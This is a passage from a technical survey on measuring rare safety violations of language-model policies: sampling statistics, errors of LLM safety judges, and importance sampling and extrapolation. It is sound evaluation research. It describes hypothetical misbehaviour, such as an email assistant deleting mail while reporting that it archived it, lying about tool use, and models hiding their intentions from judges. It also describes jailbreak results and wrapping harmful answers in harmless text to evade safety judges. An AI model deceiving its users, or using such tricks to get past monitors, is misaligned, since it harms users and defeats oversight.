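| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, which is not the violation probability V. A request with a q(c) of only 0.01% has a 63% chance of being counted. If 74% of the requests had a q(c) of 0.1% and the rest had zero, the column would show about 74%, while V would be 0.074%. For a request with no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on q(c).

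The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it gave harmful answers to more.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. Its average score is 67%. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so the average rises to 75%, and the variance between questions rises about fivefold. Repeating each question can't reduce this added variance, though it could have averaged out the noise that the lower temperature removed.

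When the violation depends on a single token, such as a choice between "archive" and "delete", a better way to remove that noise is to read q(c) directly from the model's next-token probabilities. This eliminates the second term of the variance formula. Few violations are that simple, since most unfold over a long trajectory.

### Clustered contexts

The formulas above assume that the contexts are drawn independently. Single sessions picked at random from a very large log are nearly independent. But testers often draw users or conversations and then include all of their sessions or turns, which tend to resemble one another.

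Miller adjusts the standard error by taking each pair of results in the same cluster and adding the product of their deviations from the overall average. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about shared passages, the adjusted standard error was about three times the unadjusted one. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

If all clusters have g members and any two members of a cluster have correlation ρ, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (g − 1)ρ. Suppose a tester takes 20 sessions from each of 500 email users, and the correlation is 0.2. The variance is then 4.8 times as large, so the 10,000 sessions give about the same precision as 2,100 independent ones.

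When violations are rare, the first thing to check is how many clusters they came from. The Clopper-Pearson interval for ten violations in those 10,000 sessions, 0.048% to 0.184%, is valid only if the sessions are independent. If all ten came from one user with an unusual mailbox, only one of the 500 users was affected, and the interval for the share of affected users is 0.005% to 1.1%. A single affected cluster provides little information, whatever formula is used. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the adjusted intervals were unreliable in small samples, and recommend Bayesian models that give each cluster its own rate.

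### Comparing two policies

Developers often care less about V itself than about whether a new policy lowers it. Running the old and new policies in the same contexts can make this comparison much more precise. Suppose the old email assistant has 112 violations in 100,000 sessions and the new one has 90. If each had its own set of sessions, the standard error of the difference would be about √(112 + 90), or 14 violations, so a difference of 22 could easily be chance.

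If both policies were run on the same sessions, the sessions in which both failed cancel out of the difference. Suppose there are 85 of these, leaving 27 sessions in which only the old policy failed and 5 in which only the new one did. The new policy then has 22 fewer failures, with a standard error of √(27 + 5), or just under 6, so the improvement is hard to attribute to chance. Pairing helps when the same contexts cause trouble for both policies. If the policies had failed together in only two sessions, it would have barely reduced the standard error.

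Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on capability benchmarks and found that, after pairing, most of the remaining noise usually came from the randomness of the answers, which makes repeats worthwhile. On a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest statistically significant difference between a typical pair of models was 11 percentage points with separate samples, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaged repeats. This pattern may not carry over to rare violations, because the models mostly had middling scores, where a single answer is about as likely to be right as wrong.

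Detecting a difference between two policies takes far more contexts when violations are rare. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, about 1,000 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference. For a drop in V from 0.001% to 0.0005%, the same formula gives about 4.7 million contexts for each policy, if the two policies fail on few of the same contexts.

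### Many categories at once

Developers usually track many kinds of violation together. With 20 independent categories and a 95% interval for each, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the categories and use 99.75% intervals. For a category with no violations in n runs, this raises the upper bound from about 3/n (the rule of three) to about 6/n. If all 20 categories have no violations in 100,000 runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that every rate is below about 0.006%.

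Singling out the worst category causes a related problem. If each of 20 categories has an expected count of 5, the highest count will typically be 9, so the category singled out will look nearly twice as bad as it is.

Unknown categories need a different approach, because nobody can write a judge for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) sets out how common a new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic would have to be for an audit of about 700,000 responses to find it. The calculation assumes that there are at most 10 new types and that the audit catches any type that appears at least 10 times. It allows a 5% chance of missing any type that is at least that common in the traffic.

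The chance of missing at least one of 10 types is at most the sum of the 10 separate chances, so each type may have a 0.5% chance of being missed. The threshold is the rate θ at which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000) = 0.005

For such small rates the binomial distribution is almost identical to a Poisson distribution, which falls below 10 with a probability of 0.5% when its mean is 20. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a threshold of 0.00286%. Most of the distance from the rule of three comes from requiring ten occurrences:

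| Occurrences needed | One possible new type | Up to 10 new types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00043% | 0.00076% |
| 10 | 0.00224% | 0.00286% |

The audit found no new type, which supports the claim that none was more common than 0.00286%. A type just below that threshold would still occur about 29 times in every million responses. The claim depends heavily on the audit never overlooking a type with ten occurrences. If the audit recognised only half of all occurrences and needed to recognise ten, the threshold would double. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that it wouldn't overlook such a type is thin, because it comes from one fairly common behaviour that the method would have caught in an earlier model. A larger sample won't help the audit find a behaviour it can't recognise at all.

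### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers met the same obstacle decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from 1993, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average time to failure for such a system is about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

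Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a tester may conclude from a test without failures. If the tester has no prior opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives a further time t after running without failure for a time t₀ is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, there is only a 50% chance of another 1,000. The same holds for runs of a language model if every value of V is equally likely beforehand. If a developer makes a million clean runs and then releases the policy to a million similar queries a day, the chance of a violation on the first day is about 50%. The developer would need nine million clean runs for a 90% chance of a clean first day.

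Strong prior evidence could replace some of the testing, but past success provides little of it. If n earlier products all met their target, and nothing else is known about the method that produced them, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one will meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes that is 86%, far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion.

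Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either, because testing tends to find the common faults first and leave the rare ones. In one debugging record they cite, the average time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the program must be tested again to restore confidence in it. This concern is greater for language models, because retraining produces a new policy that may behave differently in any context, and the old policy's clean runs are only indirect evidence about the new one.

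Both papers treat failures as random because the inputs are random, even when the program is deterministic. Sampling a language model's answers adds a second source of randomness but does not change the arithmetic for V. Tests of a language model must also statistically represent actual use, which is probably harder to achieve for a general-purpose assistant than for an autopilot.

One way round the limit is to combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates, which is valid if each rate was measured on the failures of the safeguards before it. For example, if a policy has a violation probability of 0.0001 and a filter misses 1% of that policy's violations, the combined probability is one in a million. If the 1% comes from a separate benchmark, the calculation assumes that the filter does equally well on the policy's violations. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that checked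 a similar assumption with 27 independently written versions of one program. On a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. Similarly, an unusual request that leads a policy to commit a violation may well lead its filter to miss it.

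One part of the older argument does not apply to language models. An autopilot takes in about ten inputs a second, and testing it faster than real time is difficult. Butler and Finelli concede that a system with rare inputs and quick tests is different. If inputs arrive once a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the million years become 16 days. A developer can likewise run thousands of copies of a model in parallel, without waiting for users. Unlike ordinary software, a language model also assigns probabilities to its outputs. These allow importance sampling, which makes rare outputs common and then corrects for the change.

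Plain sampling still needs 3 billion runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that V is below one in a billion. That is about the number of messages ChatGPT received in a day in 2025. A person or a program must also label every trajectory, and at that scale even very rare labelling mistakes would outnumber the violations.

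## How errors of the judge distort the estimate

The sampling formulas assume that every label is correct. In practice, a judge decides which trajectories belong to the unsafe set, so the fraction of runs flagged estimates the probability that the judge flags a trajectory. When violations are rare, this probability can be far from V.

### Flags and violations

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of violations that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe trajectories that it leaves unflagged. Flags come from both violations and safe trajectories, so

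flag rate = sensitivity × V + (1 − specificity) × (1 − V)

Suppose V is 0.0001 and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.999. A million runs contain about 100 violations, and the judge flags about 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 safe runs. The flag rate is therefore 0.00109, about eleven times V, and about 8% of the flags are true.

This flag rate also barely changes when V changes. If a retrained policy had no violations, the judge would still flag 1,000 runs in a million. If V doubled, the number of flags would rise by only 8%.

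When violations are common, the distortion goes the other way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two kinds of error cancel at one particular rate, which for violations is

V = (1 − specificity)/((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

For the example judge, the flag rate equals the violation probability V when V is about 1%. The flag rate is too high when V is lower than that and too low when V is higher.

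Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge's usefulness when violations are rare. At V = 0.0001, the example judge is right 99.9% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

### Inverting the relation

If we know the sensitivity and specificity, we can solve for V:

V = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a 1978 correction for the results of imperfect screening tests. In the example it gives 0.00009/0.899, or 0.0001, which is the correct value. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in the specificity can change the estimate greatly. The same flag rate would give a V of 0.00021 if the specificity were 0.9991, and a slightly negative V if it were 0.9989.

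Testers have to estimate the specificity from outputs that people have labelled. Write f for the flag rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, n for the number of machine-labelled runs, and m₀ and m₁ for the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs with human labels. The variance of the corrected estimate, as Lee and colleagues give it, is then approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − V)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + V² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

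Uncertainty about the sensitivity has little effect on the estimate because its term carries the factor V². With 100 labelled violations, it adds a standard error of about 3% of V. The specificity term has no such factor, and with 1,000 labelled safe outputs it alone gives a standard error of 0.0011, or eleven times V. Reducing this error to 10% of V would take about 12 million labelled safe outputs, but people could get the same precision without a judge by labelling a million random runs. Roughly, the correction reduces the number of human labels needed only if false alarms are rarer than violations.

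Judges are often too inaccurate to improve on human labels alone, even for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues examined seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to give the corrected estimate a lower variance than an estimate made directly from the same number of human labels.

Real calibration sets also tend to be small. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not similar. The specificity estimate came from 94 dissimilar pairs, of which the model got 91 right, so the Clopper-Pearson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.7% to 9%. That much uncertainty may be tolerable for something common, but it would make the estimate useless for a violation that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

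The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new outputs as on the labelled ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions, measuring judge quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging one model's answers and 0.09 when judging another's. Applying one model's calibration to both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The judge was assessing correctness, but comparisons of violation rates have the same weakness. If the judge's specificity were 0.999 for an old policy and 0.998 for a new, wordier one, the new policy's flag rate would be almost twice as high even if both had the same very small V.

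### Where to spend human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a large machine-labelled sample with a small one that both people and the judge have labelled. It starts with the violation rate that people found in the small sample and adjusts it by how the flag rates differ:

estimate of V = human rate in small sample + λ × (flag rate in large sample − flag rate in small sample)

The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. The original version sets λ to 1. For the example judge, this would require about ten times as many human labels as ignoring the judge, because the judge's mistakes outnumber the violations. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the variance. Here that is about 0.08, which saves only about 7% of the human labels.

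The trouble is that a random human sample consists almost entirely of safe, unflagged runs. A stratified audit samples flagged and unflagged runs separately:

V = f × (share of flagged runs that are violations) + (1 − f) × (share of unflagged runs that are violations)

In the example, people could review all 1,090 flagged runs and find the 90 violations among them. That removes every false alarm, so the judge's specificity no longer matters, but the number of violations it missed is still unknown. If reviewers check 10,000 random unflagged runs and find no violations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 300 missed violations in the million runs. The total could therefore be from 90 to 390, when the true number is 100. If reviewers checked 100,000 and found none, the upper limit on the total would fall to 120.

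If the judge gives a score, reviewers can concentrate on unflagged runs that scored close to the threshold. When they check one in ten of those, each violation they find counts as ten. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also groups outputs by the judge's confidence. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to ranges that the human labels support. This adds some bias but lowers the variance. The grouped version had up to about 30% less mean squared error than the best alternative tested, and it helped most when human labels were scarce.

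Testers may also add extra violations to the human-labelled set to measure sensitivity. The Rogan-Gladen estimator allows this because it uses separate error rates for safe and unsafe outputs. Prediction-powered inference needs the human-labelled set to have the same mix of outputs as the large sample, or weights that restore that mix.

### How reliable judges of harm are

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from a jailbreak benchmark, a collection of attempts to get round models' safety training. They then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles, including as stories. Human labels hardly changed, but some of the judges' did:

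| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Sensitivity, story | Specificity, original | Specificity, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% | 64% | 78% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 30% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 88% | 82% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 88% | 94% |

Each answer changes a score by two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. Specificity is probably much higher on ordinary conversations than on jailbreak attempts, but even a specificity of 99% would produce about 100 false alarms for every violation when V = 0.0001.

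The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Its researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with four kinds of attack, and had an automatic judge called StrongREJECT score the answers. People then rated 6,642 answers that the judge had flagged, and counted partial compliance as harmful. Only 1,437 of the flagged answers, or 22%, were harmful by that standard. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round.)

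Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of these answers. The HarmBench classifier was right on only 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to direct requests. A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. JailJudge scored a harmful answer from the same model higher than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Averaging several judges didn't help either, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

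The "coin flip" in the title applies only to the audited answers. StrongREJECT had already wrongly flagged every harmless one, so the set contains none of the easy refusals that make up most safe answers. The 22% is the share of flags that were correct, and neither it nor the 45% measures a judge's accuracy on all outputs.

Still, the result matters for any test that counts a request as soon as one answer is flagged. On one model, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request was the most successful when judged by its flags, but the least successful after a correction for false alarms. Angell and colleagues use the same judge to count requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000. They require a score of at least 0.75 and the audit required more than 0.5, but these rules are equivalent on the five-step scale that Angell and colleagues describe. The 22% may not carry over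 to their answers, since many of the audited answers came from attacks. If it did, and each flag were independently right 22% of the time, a request would need 13 flags before we could be 95% sure that at least one was right.

Judges can also undercount harm. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labelled 618 responses to attacks without seeing the automatic grader's verdicts. The annotator judged 494 attacks successful and the grader judged 402 successful, and they agreed on 342 of these. Measured against the annotator's labels, the grader had a sensitivity of 69% and a precision of 85%. In most of the sample, the grader's five judgements had split or it had abstained, so it should be more accurate on other responses. But the annotator also disagreed with it on 17 of 80 responses where the five judgements had been unanimous.

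Some of the disagreement may be over responses that have no correct label. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports an audit of 240 responses in which two people, after reconciling their labels, still classed 108 as ambiguous or partly compliant. GPT-4o matched the human label on 78% of the other 132. Many of the 240 responses were chosen because automatic judges disagreed on them.

How much judges agree also depends on the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six general-purpose models as judges, without human labels. The judges mostly agreed about violence. On advice in regulated fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most answers unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other five labeled most of them safe. High agreement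 can also be misleading. When the researchers translated the advice answers into five languages, the safety labels from the judge Command-A agreed 98.7% of the time. But their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09, because nearly all the labels were "safe" and would have agreed almost as often by chance.

### Changing the rate without changing the policy

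Suppose the email company raises its judge's threshold, so that sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and specificity rises from 0.999 to 0.9999. With V still at 0.0001, the judge now flags about 170 runs in a million instead of 1,090. A chart of weekly flags would show an 84% drop, caused entirely by the change in threshold.

Replacing the judge can have a similar effect. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports labels from two judges on about 3,150 responses in ten languages. GPT-4o labeled 417 responses unsafe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 478 unsafe, 15% more. Rankings of models may be more stable than rates. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced the judge in a comparison of 15 models, only 5 of the 105 model pairs changed order. However, both judges in that comparison came from OpenAI, so they may share a bias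 toward OpenAI's models.

Williams and colleagues fix their grader prompts before a model's release and run the same graders on real traffic afterwards. This makes the two rates comparable, but false alarms in both can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If V were 0.0001 in the test and 0.0002 in use, the example judge would give flag rates of 0.00109 and 0.00118. The forecast would seem to be off by about 8%, although the violation rate had doubled.

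The judge may also see either the model's full output or only part of it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can show it to the judge, but outside testers usually can't. To test the effect of this access, Williams and colleagues had three OpenAI models answer messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared the resulting rates of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use, with rates in real traffic. The mean multiplicative error (the ratio of the larger rate to the smaller) was 2.5× when the judge saw the reasoning and 3.1× when it didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). With five models, Sheahan and Carroll found errors of 3.6× with the reasoning and 4.0× without it.

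The reasoning may still matter, because a test with so few categories of behaviour could easily miss a real effect, and averaging obscures large differences between the categories. For concealed uncertainty, where a model hides its doubts about an answer, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled without the reasoning, which makes sense because the doubts may appear nowhere else. The comparison rates also came from automatic graders, so a violation that those graders missed in real traffic would not count as an error, with or without the reasoning.

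### Violations that the judge cannot see

If the email assistant deletes messages and reports that it archived them, a judge that reads only the final message has a sensitivity of zero for this violation, however capable it is. Giving the judge the tool calls or the state of the mailbox would solve the problem.

Some violations may leave no trace in anything the judge receives, and human labels can't correct for them if the reviewers work from the same record. Say a policy has 100 visible violations and 300 hidden ones in a million runs, and the judge flags 90 of the visible ones and none of the hidden ones. Reviewers label the hidden ones safe, so they measure the judge's sensitivity as 90% when it is about 23%. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives a V of 0.0001, a quarter of the true value, and more labels from these reviewers would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

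Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully in ways that evade their judge. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model's reasoning revealing its intent. They think current models' reasoning generally does, but future models may reason less legibly, leave out key steps or learn to hide their intentions.

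Simple changes to an answer can hide harm from a judge. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each of 50 harmful answers, WildGuard, which had been the most accurate of their four judges, missed all 50. Testers can look for such gaps by planting known violations among the trajectories and counting how many the judge flags, but this measures the judge's sensitivity only to the kinds of violation they thought to plant.

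## Estimating violations too rare for plain sampling

Plain sampling takes about a million runs to measure a violation probability of one in 10,000 to within 10%. Importance sampling can take far fewer. The tester runs a different policy that commits the violation often, then corrects for the difference between the two policies.

### Drawing from another distribution

Take a fixed context c and call the policy under test the target. The target produces a trajectory τ with probability p(τ | c). A second policy, the *proposal distribution*, produces the same trajectory with probability g(τ | c). The violation probability is the sum of p over the unsafe set U, and multiplying and dividing each term by g leaves the sum unchanged:

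q(c) = Σ g(τ | c) × [p(τ | c)/g(τ | c)], summed over all trajectories τ in U

This is also an average over runs of the proposal, in which each violation counts as its weight, w(τ) = p(τ | c)/g(τ | c), and each safe trajectory counts as zero. So the tester runs the proposal k times, adds up the violations' weights and divides by k. The result equals q(c) on average, provided the proposal can produce every violation that the target can. To find a weight, the tester feeds the finished trajectory through both models and multiplies the token probabilities from each to get p(τ | c) and g(τ | c).

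Suppose the email assistant wrongly deletes mail with probability 0.0001 in some context, and the proposal does so with probability 0.1. Suppose also that every violating output has a weight of 0.001. In 500 draws, the tester sees about 50 deletions, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.0001. Its relative standard error is

√((1 − 0.1)/(500 × 0.1)) ≈ 13%

Plain sampling would need about 556,000 runs for the same precision, roughly 1,100 times as many.

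That saving depends on the weights being equal. If their standard deviation is s times their mean, and the proposal commits violations with probability G, the relative standard error becomes

√(((1 + s²)/G − 1)/k)

With s = 3, the 500 draws give an error of 44%, even though they still contain about 50 violations.

The ideal proposal would produce only violations, in the same proportions as the target does. Every draw would then have a weight of exactly q(c), so a single draw would give the answer. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because calculating its probabilities requires knowing q(c), but a good proposal approximates it by making violations common without changing which ones are typical.

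### Violations that the proposal misses

Now suppose the assistant can go wrong in two ways. It deletes the newsletters with probability 0.00002, and it creates a filter that trashes future mail, without telling the user, with probability 0.00008. The proposal deletes newsletters in 10% of runs but creates the filter in only one run in a million. In 500 draws, the tester would see about 50 deletions, each with a weight of 0.0002, and almost certainly no filters. The estimate would be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent relative error of 13%.

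The estimator is still right on average, but that doesn't make a single test reliable. About one test in 2,000 would include a run with a filter. That run would have a weight of 80, so that test would estimate q(c) at about 16%. The other 1,999 tests would all give estimates that are too low.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Hilton (2025) describes a trade-off in choosing the proposal distribution. The proposal has to sample some of the rare cases, but if it concentrates on a tiny subset of them, the remaining cases get very large weights and the variance rises again.

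A standard check is to average the weights of all the draws, safe and unsafe, since this average should be close to 1. It wouldn't reveal that the filters are missing, because leaving them out lowers the average by only 0.00008. Taking a tenth of the draws from the target itself is a partial safeguard. If the tester calculates the weights for the mixture, no weight can exceed 10, which rules out the largest overestimates. But filters would still turn up in fewer than one test in 200. It's probably better to make a second estimate using a proposal built differently. If the two estimates differ by much more than their error bars, at least one of them is missing some violations.

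### Why long outputs are harder

The weight of an output is a product with one factor per token:

w = [p(x₁)/g(x₁)] × [p(x₂)/g(x₂)] × …

where each probability depends on the tokens before it. Small disagreements between the two models therefore multiply. Suppose the ratio typically varies by about 10% from token to token, independently of the other tokens, and the proposal still commits violations in 10% of runs. With 500 draws, the error grows quickly with length:

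| Length of output | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, any length | 13% |
| 25 tokens | 15% |
| 100 tokens | 23% |
| 400 tokens | 104% |
| 900 tokens | about 1,300% |

An agent's trajectory can easily run to thousands of tokens, but even at 400, the typical violation has a weight only 14% of the average, because a few very heavy ones raise the average. Most tests include too few of the heavy ones, so their estimates of q(c) are too low. Their error estimates are also too low, because they come from the same draws.

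### Importance sampling on open models

Angell and colleagues applied the method to the five open models and 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling test. They used altered, less safe versions of each model as proposals. Three settings defined each proposal: the strength of the alteration, the share of the original model's probabilities mixed in at each token, and the point at which the original model took over and finished the answer.

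After the handover, both distributions assign the same probability to each token, so the weight stops changing however long the answer is. If the handover happened after 25 tokens of a 400-token answer, and violations stayed as common, the error in the table would be 15% instead of 104%. Mixing token by token gives a weaker guarantee than mixing whole outputs, because it limits the ratio for each token but the product of many ratios can still be huge.

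Angell and colleagues chose the settings with the cross-entropy method. They generated answers under many randomly chosen settings and had the judge mark the harmful ones. They weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the random mix of settings. They then chose the settings that gave these weighted answers the highest average log-probability, which brings the proposal as close as possible to the ideal one. Trying a new combination of settings only requires another pass over the existing answers. They chose the settings using 10% of the requests and used a single proposal per model for all requests.

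A stronger alteration produced more harmful answers, but they were less like the target's, so the weights varied more. On every model, the chosen proposal had a lower squared error than alternatives of varying strength. But the search can't correct for violations that every candidate misses, because it uses only the violations the candidates produced.

Estimates from 1,000 draws per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say 500 are enough to estimate probabilities on the order of 0.0001. They also tested two models on ordinary questions that might lead to sycophancy or made-up facts, using 20 for each trait. Importance sampling did at least as well as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

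A saving of 10 to 20 times is far below the 1,100 times of the ideal example. Unequal weights are one likely reason, and imprecise reference values are another. At a probability of 0.0001, 10,000 plain samples contain one violation on average, so the reference has a relative error of 100%. The comparison also left out requests with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, which were 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B.

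The smallest estimates are therefore almost untested. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. An estimate of zero means only that none of the draws produced a harmful answer.

### False alarms and longer interactions

Importance sampling reduces the sampling error but not the error from the judge's false alarms. In the example with 500 draws, about 450 are safe, each with a weight of about 1.1. If the judge wrongly flags one, it adds 0.0022 to the estimate, 22 times the true value. With a specificity of 0.999, false alarms add 0.001 on average, the same as in plain sampling. But people can read all 50 or so flagged outputs in an afternoon, whereas 556,000 plain runs would produce over 500 false alarms. The reduction in reading may be as useful as the saving in computing.

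The published tests cover single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning first. Angell and colleagues explain that the method would extend to conversations by multiplying the ratios over all the turns. The user's messages cancel out of the weight if the same simulated user talks to both models. For a reasoning model, the weight must cover the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. Both extensions make the text longer, so they are subject to the instability shown in the table.

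The tester also needs the model's weights to build the altered version and to calculate the target's probabilities. A developer has them, but an outside auditor of a commercial model usually doesn't.

### Extrapolating between two models

A different use of a less safe model avoids the weights altogether. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the scores that the target and an altered version give to each possible next token:

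blended score = α × target's score + (1 − α) × altered model's score

The blend ranges from the altered model at α = 0 to the target at α = 1. Between these values, compliance with a harmful request is often common enough to measure with a few runs. Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α rises, as long as the rate is not close to 100%. They fit a line where the rate is below 50% and extend it to α = 1.

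The procedure starts at α = 0.95 and moves towards the altered model in steps of 0.05, with 10 runs at each step, until at least half the runs comply. It then works back towards the target with 13 to 100 runs per step and stops when no run complies. If fewer than two steps give a usable rate, the estimate defaults to one in a million.

They tested path extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with requests from a set of 200 that the model refused 100 times out of 100. Some of these requests got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 runs, and the rest got none. They used AUROC to measure how well each method's estimates separated the two groups. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. Path extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, and it beat importance sampling.

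AUROC measures only the ranking, so multiplying every estimate by 100 would leave it unchanged. Estimates with a good AUROC can help decide which requests need more testing, but the probabilities themselves may still be inaccurate. The importance sampling in this comparison also used the altered model without the tuning, mixing and handover that Angell and colleagues relied on. The result is therefore perhaps weaker evidence against importance sampling than it looks.

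Extending a line also magnifies small errors. Suppose the compliance rate is 40% at α = 0.6 and 4% at α = 0.7. The line gives 0.00004 at α = 1. With 100 runs, the measured 4% could easily have been 2% or 6%, which would change the estimate to 0.0000025 or 0.0002. More points along the line would narrow this range, but they wouldn't help if the true curve bends before α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may fail elsewhere. More draws eventually correct the error in importance sampling, but they are not guaranteed to do so in extrapolation.

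The method needs no likelihood ratios, so weights don't explode when outputs are long. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to any pass-or-fail test, including a whole conversation with an automated attacker, but they haven't yet reported results for such a conversation.

### Rare outputs without an altered model

Some methods sample only from the target and spend more of the effort on outputs that are heading towards the rare event. In Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, the starting point is a numerical score for each output, φ(τ), and a distribution tilted towards high scores:

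tilted probability of τ ∝ p(τ | c) × exp(λφ(τ))

A larger λ gives a stronger tilt. To sample from the tilted distribution, the method takes an existing output, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that favours higher scores. It repeats this many thousands of times at each of several values of λ. A statistical technique from chemistry then combines the results and corrects for the tilt.

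Their model, TinyStories-8M, writes children's stories, and the rare event was text that is very hard to read. For one opening about a rhinoceros, they compared the method with 4.2 million plain samples, using about the same number of tokens for each. The method measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could reach. One of the least readable outputs was a story that turned into the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times, yet the model gave it a fairly high probability.

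Precision was limited in the extreme tail. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some estimates changed by nearly their full value, so they regard those as right only to an order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the event. A yes-or-no safety label cannot guide the search until it has found a violation, so a tester would have to construct a graded score that tracks the violation closely. But the basic version needs only the model's outputs, so an outside tester could use it on a commercial model if the service lets users submit a partial answer for the model to continue.

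Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. For example, if 1% of answers begin in a risky way and 1% of those end in a violation, q(c) is 0.0001. Out of 1,000 started answers, about ten begin in the risky way. The tester makes 100 copies of each, gives every copy a hundredth of the original weight, and lets the model finish them independently. About ten copies end in a violation, whereas plain sampling of 1,000 answers would probably have found none. The estimate is then 10 × 0.01/1,000, which equals the correct 0.0001.

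Liu and colleagues report better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety tasks with small and large models. The approach needs no second model, but it needs a way to recognise beginnings likely to lead to a violation. If most violations start out looking ordinary, the method will copy the wrong beginnings. Continuations of the same beginning also resemble one another, so ten violations from one beginning are weaker evidence than ten from separate ones.

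### Searching the tree of likely trajectories

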